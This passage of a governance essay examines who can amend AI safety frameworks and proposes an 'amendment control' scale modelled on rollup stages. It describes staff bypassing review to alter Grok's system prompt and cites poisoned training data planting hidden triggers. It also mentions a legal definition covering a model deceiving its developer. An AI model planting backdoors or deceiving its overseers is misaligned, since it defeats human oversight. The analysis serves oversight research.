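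Staff can sometimes change how a rule works without amending it. The duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced some tests named in the policy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It considered the new tests better and later clarified the wording. A log of amendments would not have shown this change, just as it would not show that judges had reinterpreted a constitution.

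Anthropic has other ways of detecting such departures. Employees can report suspected violations anonymously, without going through the officer. About once a year, an outside organisation reviews whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. These checks can reveal that Anthropic broke a rule, but they can't establish whether a change to the rules was justified.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks

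OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. In the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the board must approve a change to the safety rules before it takes effect.

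In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework and planned to deal with it through other policies. The company gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Before doing so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

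Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds at which the company should strengthen its protections. The company itself controls revisions to the framework. It published the first version in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025, each time with a post describing the main changes. Internal governance bodies oversee how the company responds when a model reaches a threshold.

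Outsiders cannot block a change to any of the five documents:

| Document | Who proposes a change | Who approves it | Notice before it takes effect | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | Anthropic | Anthropic, through its official processes | None promised | None promised |
| Responsible Scaling Policy, July 2026 | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, after consulting the Trust | Publication by the effective date | Change log |
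| Model Spec, October 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | Latest version announced on the day of publication | Dated versions |
| Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | OpenAI, with review by its Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate; board can reverse | None promised | Change log |
| Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, internally | None promised | Separate versions and announcements |

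### The change to Grok's system prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the AI company xAI's chatbot, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. The next day, xAI announced that someone had changed the instructions in Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 am Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said the person, whom it did not name, had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes.

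It was the second such incident in three months. In February, users had found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Donald Trump or xAI's owner, Elon Musk, of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive blamed an employee who had made the change without asking for approval.

After the May incident, xAI announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the software platform GitHub so that the public could comment on changes. It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. A team would also monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Publication lets outsiders see a change only after xAI has made it, and they cannot reject it.

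Another failure in July showed that the published prompt might not contain everything that influenced the chatbot. Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said an update to the software that fed Grok instructions had reactivated old code for 16 hours. One of the instructions was not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. People reading the prompts on GitHub could not confirm that Grok was receiving only the published instructions. L2BEAT addresses the same problem on rollups by asking for code that anyone can compile and compare with what is running.

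Anthropic plans a broader internal check for when AI can automate much of its research. It intends to log all critical development activities and use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders, and training that departs from Claude's constitution. It also recommends that the industry adopt controls that even a company's chief executive could not easily get around. Monitoring the logs could detect a change like the one at xAI even if nobody edited a public document. But the company would run the monitoring, so outsiders would depend on it to report what it found.

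### What developers must disclose by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must review the framework at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons for it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including failure to follow the framework.

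The law therefore makes it harder to ignore a published rule, but a company can still change the rule without California's approval and explain the change afterwards. Anthropic addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance frameworks, so an amendment to its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the document outsiders know best, might not trigger the 30-day requirement.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires signatories to give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy of any framework update within five business days of confirming it. The update must include a version number, a date, and a change log explaining what changed and why. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed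 the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

The European deadline is much shorter than California's, but both fall after the decision. Suppose a developer relaxes a testing requirement on Monday 1 March 2027 and releases a model under the new rule that Friday. The developer would have to send the new framework to the AI Office by Monday 8 March, when the model was already in use. The public in California might not see it until 31 March. SB 53 also requires a transparency report when the model is released. The report describes the steps taken under the framework, so it might reveal the change earlier.

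The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can respond under the AI Act by demanding information, evaluating a model, and ordering its developer to restrict or withdraw it. This gives companies a reason not to weaken a framework carelessly, but the new rule stays in force until the regulator discovers a problem and acts on it.

### Rules enforced by computer chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, 2025) proposes making safety rules harder to bypass by building their enforcement into the chips that run AI systems. The design, called FlexHEG, adds a second processor that monitors how the AI chip is used and can enforce rules on it. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering. The design would be open source so that people who distrust one another could all inspect it.

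Such a device could limit the computing power used in a training run, or let a model operate only after it had passed agreed tests. It could also prove to an outsider, without revealing the model, that a developer had followed a rule. Two rival countries might use this to check each other's compliance with a treaty.

FlexHEG is flexible because people can update the rules after the chips are installed. A permanent limit on computing power could become useless once developers learned to train dangerous models with less. But allowing updates means the device needs a way to determine whose updates to accept. One solution is a multisig like a rollup's, with the signers' public keys stored on the device.

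The choice of signers would depend on the agreement the chips were enforcing. Some possible arrangements are:

| Who must sign | Who could change the rules | Who could block a change |
|---|---|---|
| The chip manufacturer | The manufacturer alone | The manufacturer |
| One government | That government alone | That government |
| Two rival governments | Only both together | Either one |
| Any five of seven governments | Any five | Any three |
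| Any five of seven governments and the chip's owner | Five governments and the owner together | Any three governments or the owner |

Requiring both governments to sign any change would suit a treaty between rivals, since neither could loosen the limits alone. But either could also block a repair, as could any member of a security council that needs all 13 members to sign.

Whether to require the owner's signature is a similar choice. Requiring it would let an AI company veto any tightening of its own rules, but leaving it out would let other parties impose new restrictions on chips the owner had already bought and might depend on. An agreement could set different requirements for tightening and loosening, for example by letting regulators tighten a limit alone but requiring the owner and several governments to agree before anyone loosens it. The device would then need a precise definition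 of "tighter", which is easy to write for a limit on computing power but much harder for a safety test.

Signatures would also have to cover everything a rule depends on. If the chip requires a model to pass a test, whoever can edit the test can change the rule without touching the chip's software. The manufacturer could also undermine the arrangement by installing its own key in the factory, so the other parties would need to inspect the chips as well as read the published design.

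Offline licensing, a simpler scheme that Petrie proposed in 2024 for enforcing export controls, would let a regulator change what a company may do without an update. A chip performs a fixed amount of computation and then stops until its owner installs a new licence. The regulator that signs the licences could impose a new condition by refusing to renew the licence of any owner who didn't meet it. The owner would have until the current licence ran out to comply, but would have no say in the condition unless the law provided one.

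## Could the rollup criteria grade AI safety specifications?

The main AI safety and transparency indices don't grade who can change a developer's rules. Some record how the rules have changed, and one little-known proposal comes closer.

### What existing indices measure

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies using evidence on 37 indicators. Two concern rule changes. One covers whether a company publishes its system prompts, with past versions and reasons. The other covers whether it publishes a detailed specification of how its models should behave, ideally with a dated history. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published such a specification by June 2026. Both indicators reward openness about edits, so a company that rewrote its rules every week without outside approval could still do well on them by publishing each version.

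The reviewers also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause development. They want OpenAI's leaders to lose the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a deployment without the executives' consent. Both points bear on control, but they concern decisions made under the rules, and someone who can rewrite the rules can get around those decisions.

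Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Anthropic received some credit because its board approves policy changes, but that credit came under a criterion about whether the board has a risk committee.

The researchers could detect some rules becoming weaker by scoring successive versions. In February 2025, xAI's framework described what the company "would" do, and by August it described what the company "may" do. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function". Both companies lost points, but only after they had made the changes. A grade for control over amendments could have warned readers beforehand that no outsider could block the changes.

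*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Two of these cover whether a company publishes a change log and a versioning procedure for its model, but not for the rules the model should follow. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, although the researchers also replaced many of the indicators.

The closest proposal is *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which includes a scale for how well a company has documented who may decide what about its AI agents. A company at the lowest level has recorded no role, limit or policy in a form that a computer could check. The author expects most companies to be at one of the two lowest levels for their high-stakes decisions, and says nobody has validated the scale. The scale measures how checkable the records are, so a company could presumably score well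 even if its records showed that one executive decides everything.

### Five ways to change what a system permits

L2BEAT has had trouble applying its stages even to rollups built for a single application, and L2BEAT proposed displaying those separately. An AI system differs much more from an ordinary rollup. If it has a safety specification, someone could change at least five components, as the DNA screener shows:

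| Component | What it does | How someone could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sets the permitted risk | Exempt regular customers |
| World model | Estimates what harm a sequence could do | Mark a toxin gene as harmless |
| Verifier | Checks each order against the limit | Accept any order whose check takes too long |
| Model weights, the numbers learned in training | Interpret the sequence and the customer's stated purpose | Retrain the model to overlook one family of viruses |
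| Deployment settings | Determine which orders go through the screener | Send one customer's orders around it |

Control over any one of these is enough to let dangerous orders through. A council that guards only the specification therefore gives little protection.

Engineers who run services on protected hardware have a similar problem. *TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a proposal on the forum of the Ethereum research organisation Flashbots, warns that "the system is only as decentralized as its least decentralized part." It therefore proposes a public contract that lists the approved configuration as well as the approved programs.

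Deployment settings are easy to overlook because they can differ between customers. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, Anthropic's published constitution did not govern the version of Claude that it supplied to the US Department of Defense. If so, even a perfect grade for control over the constitution would not have applied to that version.

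### Council members who don't depend on the developer

An AI council could easily adopt L2BEAT's minimum of eight members and 75% threshold, but these numbers help only if the members are independent of the developer. Counting one company's keys as a single member would not ensure independence, because an AI expert may hold a separate key and still depend on the developer for research money, access to models or a future job.

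The Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies asks whether outside evaluators have financial or governance ties to the company or depend on it commercially. A rater could ask the same about council members and count anyone with strong ties as part of the developer.

*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that citizens and developers keep revising the constitution of a national AI model together. In the paper's simulation, 1,000 citizens propose and contest provisions, and a committee of 50 decides. Developers hold half of the committee's seats, and randomly chosen citizens hold the rest. A provision passes with half of the votes.

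The researchers counted a run as successful if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded as long as no more than 55% of citizens were trying to insert harmful provisions. When developers held three-quarters of the seats, citizens did almost no damage even if all of them were corrupt.

However, the simulation assumes that every developer is honest, which is false when a developer captures the process. In the simulation, corrupt members vote for a harmful provision 95% of the time, and honest members do so by mistake 15% of the time. At these rates, a harmful provision would pass about 93% of the time if all 25 developers were corrupt and all 25 citizens were honest.

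With a 75% threshold, it would need 38 votes and would almost never pass. But the developers could then block every repair, because the 25 citizens could not reach 38 votes without them. Giving developers more seats makes both problems worse. A council should therefore give a developer and its dependants too few seats to block a vote, which means at most two seats on a council that needs six of eight votes.

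### Objecting instead of leaving

L2BEAT's exit window protects people who can withdraw before a harmful change. If a DNA company loosens its screening, more of its customers' orders will go through, so they have little reason to leave, and the people in danger may never have heard of the company.

If the company handles 200,000 orders a year, a permitted risk of one in a million per order allows at most 0.2 expected harmful orders a year, while a risk of one in a thousand allows up to 200. A potential victim cannot reduce that number by using another supplier.

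A delay would still be useful if somebody could block the change before it took effect. The exit window formula then becomes:

objection window = delay − time to test the change − time to decide an objection

If testing takes 20 days and a decision takes three, a 30-day delay leaves seven days to object. But if the company announces the new text on the first day and gives testers access only on day 15, the window is 30 − 15 − 20 − 3 = −8 days. Outsiders need time with the system that will apply the text, as well as with the text itself.

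Someone also has to decide who may object. If anyone could, attackers might flood the process with objections. Beltoft and colleagues limited their committee to 20 items per round, and even when everyone was honest, an average of 465 items were waiting after 100 rounds. When corrupt citizens challenged every provision they reviewed, the queue averaged 2,737 items across the corruption levels tested. Such a flood would block rule changes if each objection suspended a change until the committee heard it, but if unheard objections expired, serious ones would be lost among the rest.

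A more workable arrangement would let any two of five bodies suspend a change until the council had answered their objection and voted again. The bodies would represent people outside the company, and could include a public health agency, a biosecurity institute and a panel of randomly chosen citizens. Letting one body veto changes permanently would be riskier, because it could block every repair.

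The right to object also needs an equivalent of forced transactions, since a developer could ignore objections or claim it never received them. The objecting bodies could file their objections with an outside registry, and the verifier would not load a new specification until the registry confirmed that no objection was pending.

### What counts as an emergency?

At Stage 2, a rollup's council may act quickly only when a contract can confirm an error. The nearest legal equivalent for AI is the definition of a "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, the definition covers four events:

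- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

This definition works for its purpose, which is to make developers report incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It would be a poor trigger for emergency amendments, because three of the events require harm to have happened already, and recognising the fourth takes judgement about what the model was doing.

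The operators of a DNA screener could agree on a narrower trigger. Outside laboratories could keep a secret set of sequences that everyone on the council accepts are dangerous, and regularly submit some of them as test orders. If the verifier approved one, a computer could confirm the error without human judgment. If two independently built verifiers disagreed about the same order, that would also reveal an error, although somebody would still have to determine which one was wrong.

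Such triggers miss any danger that nobody has put on the list. The council also needs the power to act on its own judgement, but that power can be limited to stopping things. For example, it could reject one class of orders for 14 days without changing the permanent rules. A corrupt council could then obstruct the system, but could not make it accept a pathogen. Stopping orders can also do harm, for instance by delaying material a hospital needs for a diagnostic test, so the stop should expire, as a pause on a Stage 1 rollup does.

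### What outsiders can inspect

L2BEAT can check whether a rollup's published source code matches the contracts on Ethereum. A rater could do part of this for an AI system by using a cryptographic fingerprint to check that a company is using the approved specification and the same weights that evaluators tested. But people cannot find out what the model will do by reading its weights, as they can with a contract by reading its source code.

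Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* why secret changes to a model are hard to find. Security tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned training data may leave no obvious trace in the finished model. In one experiment they cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An employee with access to the training data could therefore change a model's behaviour without editing any document that a council controls.

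Banerjee and Aarne found no framework that defines security levels for protecting AI systems from such tampering. They recommend securing the computers used for training, auditing the data, examining the finished model, and monitoring it in use. A rater could record whether an independent organisation had checked each of these, but that would be weaker evidence than reading a contract.

The verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues propose would reduce the need to trust the weights, but users would depend more on the verifier and the world model. Some of this material would also have to stay secret, since a complete list of forbidden DNA sequences would help someone make a weapon. The public could see the secret material's fingerprints and the inspectors' names, but only the inspectors could see the contents.

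### Objections to grading amendment control

#### A lawful majority can be captured

Six of eight council members might hold their seats legitimately and still act for one party, for instance after a government had spent several years replacing them. A council captured this way would still get full marks if the grade were based on signatures. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, expect politicians to take an interest in AI specifications. A small edit can affect everything a later model learns, a political aide can draft it without technical help, and voters can understand it.

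*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) raises the broader criticism that publishing a company's principles makes them transparent, but only democratic authorisation can make them legitimate.

Council rules can make capture slower and easier to notice. Members could serve staggered terms, with no government or company allowed to appoint more than two. Beltoft and colleagues suggest recording the losing side's wording in the constitution, along with who supported it and why. Auditors could then see if one group had lost every important vote for years.

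These measures would not stop a patient majority. Even an accurate grade of how many independent organisations must agree to a change cannot show that those organisations deserve the power to make it.

#### Slow amendment can preserve a bad rule

Suppose a flaw in the specification lets through one dangerous order every 200 days on average. During a 30-day delay, the chance of at least one such order is:

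1 − e^(−30/200) ≈ 14%

A power to stop orders largely resolves this objection, because the council could reject the affected orders on the first day and repair the specification at normal speed. It does not help when the rule is too strict, because a stop cannot make the screener accept a vaccine ingredient that it wrongly rejects. The council could grant individual exceptions, but that is another way to loosen the rules and would need its own safeguards.

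Permanent rules make the problem worse. In the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, a fifth of newly settled provisions become "core" and nobody can contest them again, so any harmful provision among them stays for good. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that a real process might allow such provisions to be reviewed.

New specifications will probably need frequent repairs, so making them hard to amend could be a mistake, as it is for young rollups in Buterin's model. A low grade should therefore show who holds the power to change the rules, without implying that the developer should give it up immediately.

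#### A grade can create false assurance

A "Level 3" grade on an AI system would not measure whether its specification was good, because a council of eight honest organisations can agree on a dangerous rule. As with L2BEAT's stages, though, people would probably take it to mean the system is safe.

The levels might also be unreliable. *AgentStripes* (2026) reviews existing maturity models for AI agents and finds none that reports how reliably it assigns its own levels. This would be easy to measure. Two teams could separately grade the same 20 arrangements. If they agreed on 14 and would have agreed on five by chance, their agreement beyond chance would be:

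(14 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 60%

Readers should then give little weight to a one-level difference between grades. Publishing this figure, giving each grade an expiry date and calling the grade a measure of "amendment control" would reduce the misunderstanding, though some people would still look only at the number.

### An illustrative scale

The following scale combines the criteria that can be adapted to AI. It is an untested illustration and covers only changes that loosen the rules or make them easier to avoid.

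| Level | Who can loosen the rules | Notice | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Unilateral | One organisation | No enforceable duty to disclose changes | No limit |
| 1: Disclosed | One organisation | An outside authority can penalise it for not disclosing a change and the reasons | No limit |
| 2: Contestable | One organisation or group, unless independent outsiders block the change | At least 30 days in advance, with access for testers | Emergency changes expire after 14 days unless the outsiders approve them |
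| 3: Shared | At least 75% of a council with eight or more independent members | At least 30 days in advance, with access for testers and a right to object | The council may only stop activity temporarily or fix an error that a computer has confirmed |

At Level 3, the system itself must also reject changes that lack the required signatures. The 75% and 30-day figures come from L2BEAT, which chose them for rollups. A real scale would need to base its notice period on how long it takes to test an AI system.

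A rater would apply the scale to all five components, and the easiest way to loosen the rules would determine the overall level. If the rater couldn't find out who controls a component, that component would count as Level 0. Many systems would then be at Level 0 overall, which would hide differences between them. The rater should therefore also publish the level of the official amendment procedure, much as L2BEAT publishes exit windows for both regular and emergency upgrades.

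### Three arrangements on the scale

#### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's board can amend this policy without advance notice, and the policy gives outsiders no way to block an amendment or enforce the public change log. It is therefore at Level 0 when considered on its own as a voluntary policy.

Anthropic could bring the official procedure to Level 2 by announcing changes 30 days in advance, giving testers access and letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust veto any loosening, even in an emergency. The veto would also have to cover amendments that would remove it. A rater would need to check how trustees gain and lose their seats before treating the Trust as independent.

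#### A framework with legal notice duties

Suppose a developer's safety framework is subject to both SB 53 and the EU code of practice. California can fine the developer for not disclosing a material change and the reasons for it, so the official procedure is at Level 1 for such changes. Faster publication could not raise it to Level 2, because no outsider has a right to block a change beforehand.

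The overall level may be lower. The EU code also requires developers to give the AI Office a description of the model's intended behaviour and its system prompt. A rater would have to find out whether developers must report later changes to the prompt, like the unauthorised one at xAI. Until then, deployment settings would count as Level 0.

A US law that required Level 2 might face a constitutional challenge. McMullan and Frazier argue that the First Amendment protects much of what companies write in AI constitutions, so the government often could not force a company to edit one. A legal power to block edits might face the same challenge. McMullan and Frazier think factual disclosure requirements and rules about an AI system's conduct are more likely to survive. The government has more freedom as a customer, so it could refuse to buy systems below Level 2.

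#### An invented council with a 30-day delay

Kestrel is a hypothetical DNA screening service. Eight organisations hold keys, six of them must sign any change, and each change takes effect 30 days after it is announced. During that time, outsiders can test the change and object. The signatures cover the specification, the world model, the verifier and the weights, and the screener rejects anything unsigned. The council's emergency powers meet the conditions for Level 3.

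On paper, Kestrel's amendment procedure is at Level 3. But the developer holds one of the eight seats and provides most of another member's budget. If a rater counts those two members as one, the council has seven independent members. A change needs the developer's two signatures and four others, so five of the seven, or 71%, can change the rules. The council then fails both the size and the threshold requirements for Level 3, but it still meets Level 2 because any three of the other members can block a change.

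Two of the developer's engineers can also bypass the council and send a sequence straight to the machines that make the DNA. This is meant for urgent orders, but they could send a dangerous sequence this way even if all eight organisations had refused to permit it. Kestrel is therefore at Level 0 overall.

Both problems are fixable. The council could replace the dependent member, and the machines could require a valid certificate from the verifier for every order.

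| Arrangement | Official procedure | Easiest way around it | Overall level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | 0 | Staff can reinterpret a rule without amending it | 0 |
| Framework with legal notice duties | 1 | A change to the system prompt may go unreported | 0 |
| Kestrel as built | 2 | Two engineers can bypass the screener | 0 |
| Kestrel after both repairs | 3 | None found | 3 |

### Evidence an outside rater would lack

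Without public contracts to read, someone grading an AI developer would have to rely mostly on what the company disclosed. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. Only five of the nine companies answered its latest survey. The institute also leaves out of its grading how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, because they rarely publish this.

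To grade Anthropic's policy, a rater would need records of who can retrain Claude or edit its system prompts, and of each time staff interpreted an unclear rule. It would also help to know whether the board approved any amendments against the Trust's advice.

The most useful evidence about the framework with legal notice duties might be in the unredacted updates sent to the AI Office, which the public may never see. A rater would also need to know which changes the developer judged too small to be material. California could require companies to publish a list of those judgments, which would probably be easier to defend in court than requiring them to change the rules themselves.

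Kestrel's rater would need the council members' accounts to check for financial ties, and a complete list of the places where the company makes DNA. Protected hardware could show which program and settings a machine was using, but it could not reveal a machine the company had left off the list. "None found" in the table therefore depends on how thoroughly the rater searched. The published grade should include the search date, the name of the organisation that did the search, and the sites and records it could examine.
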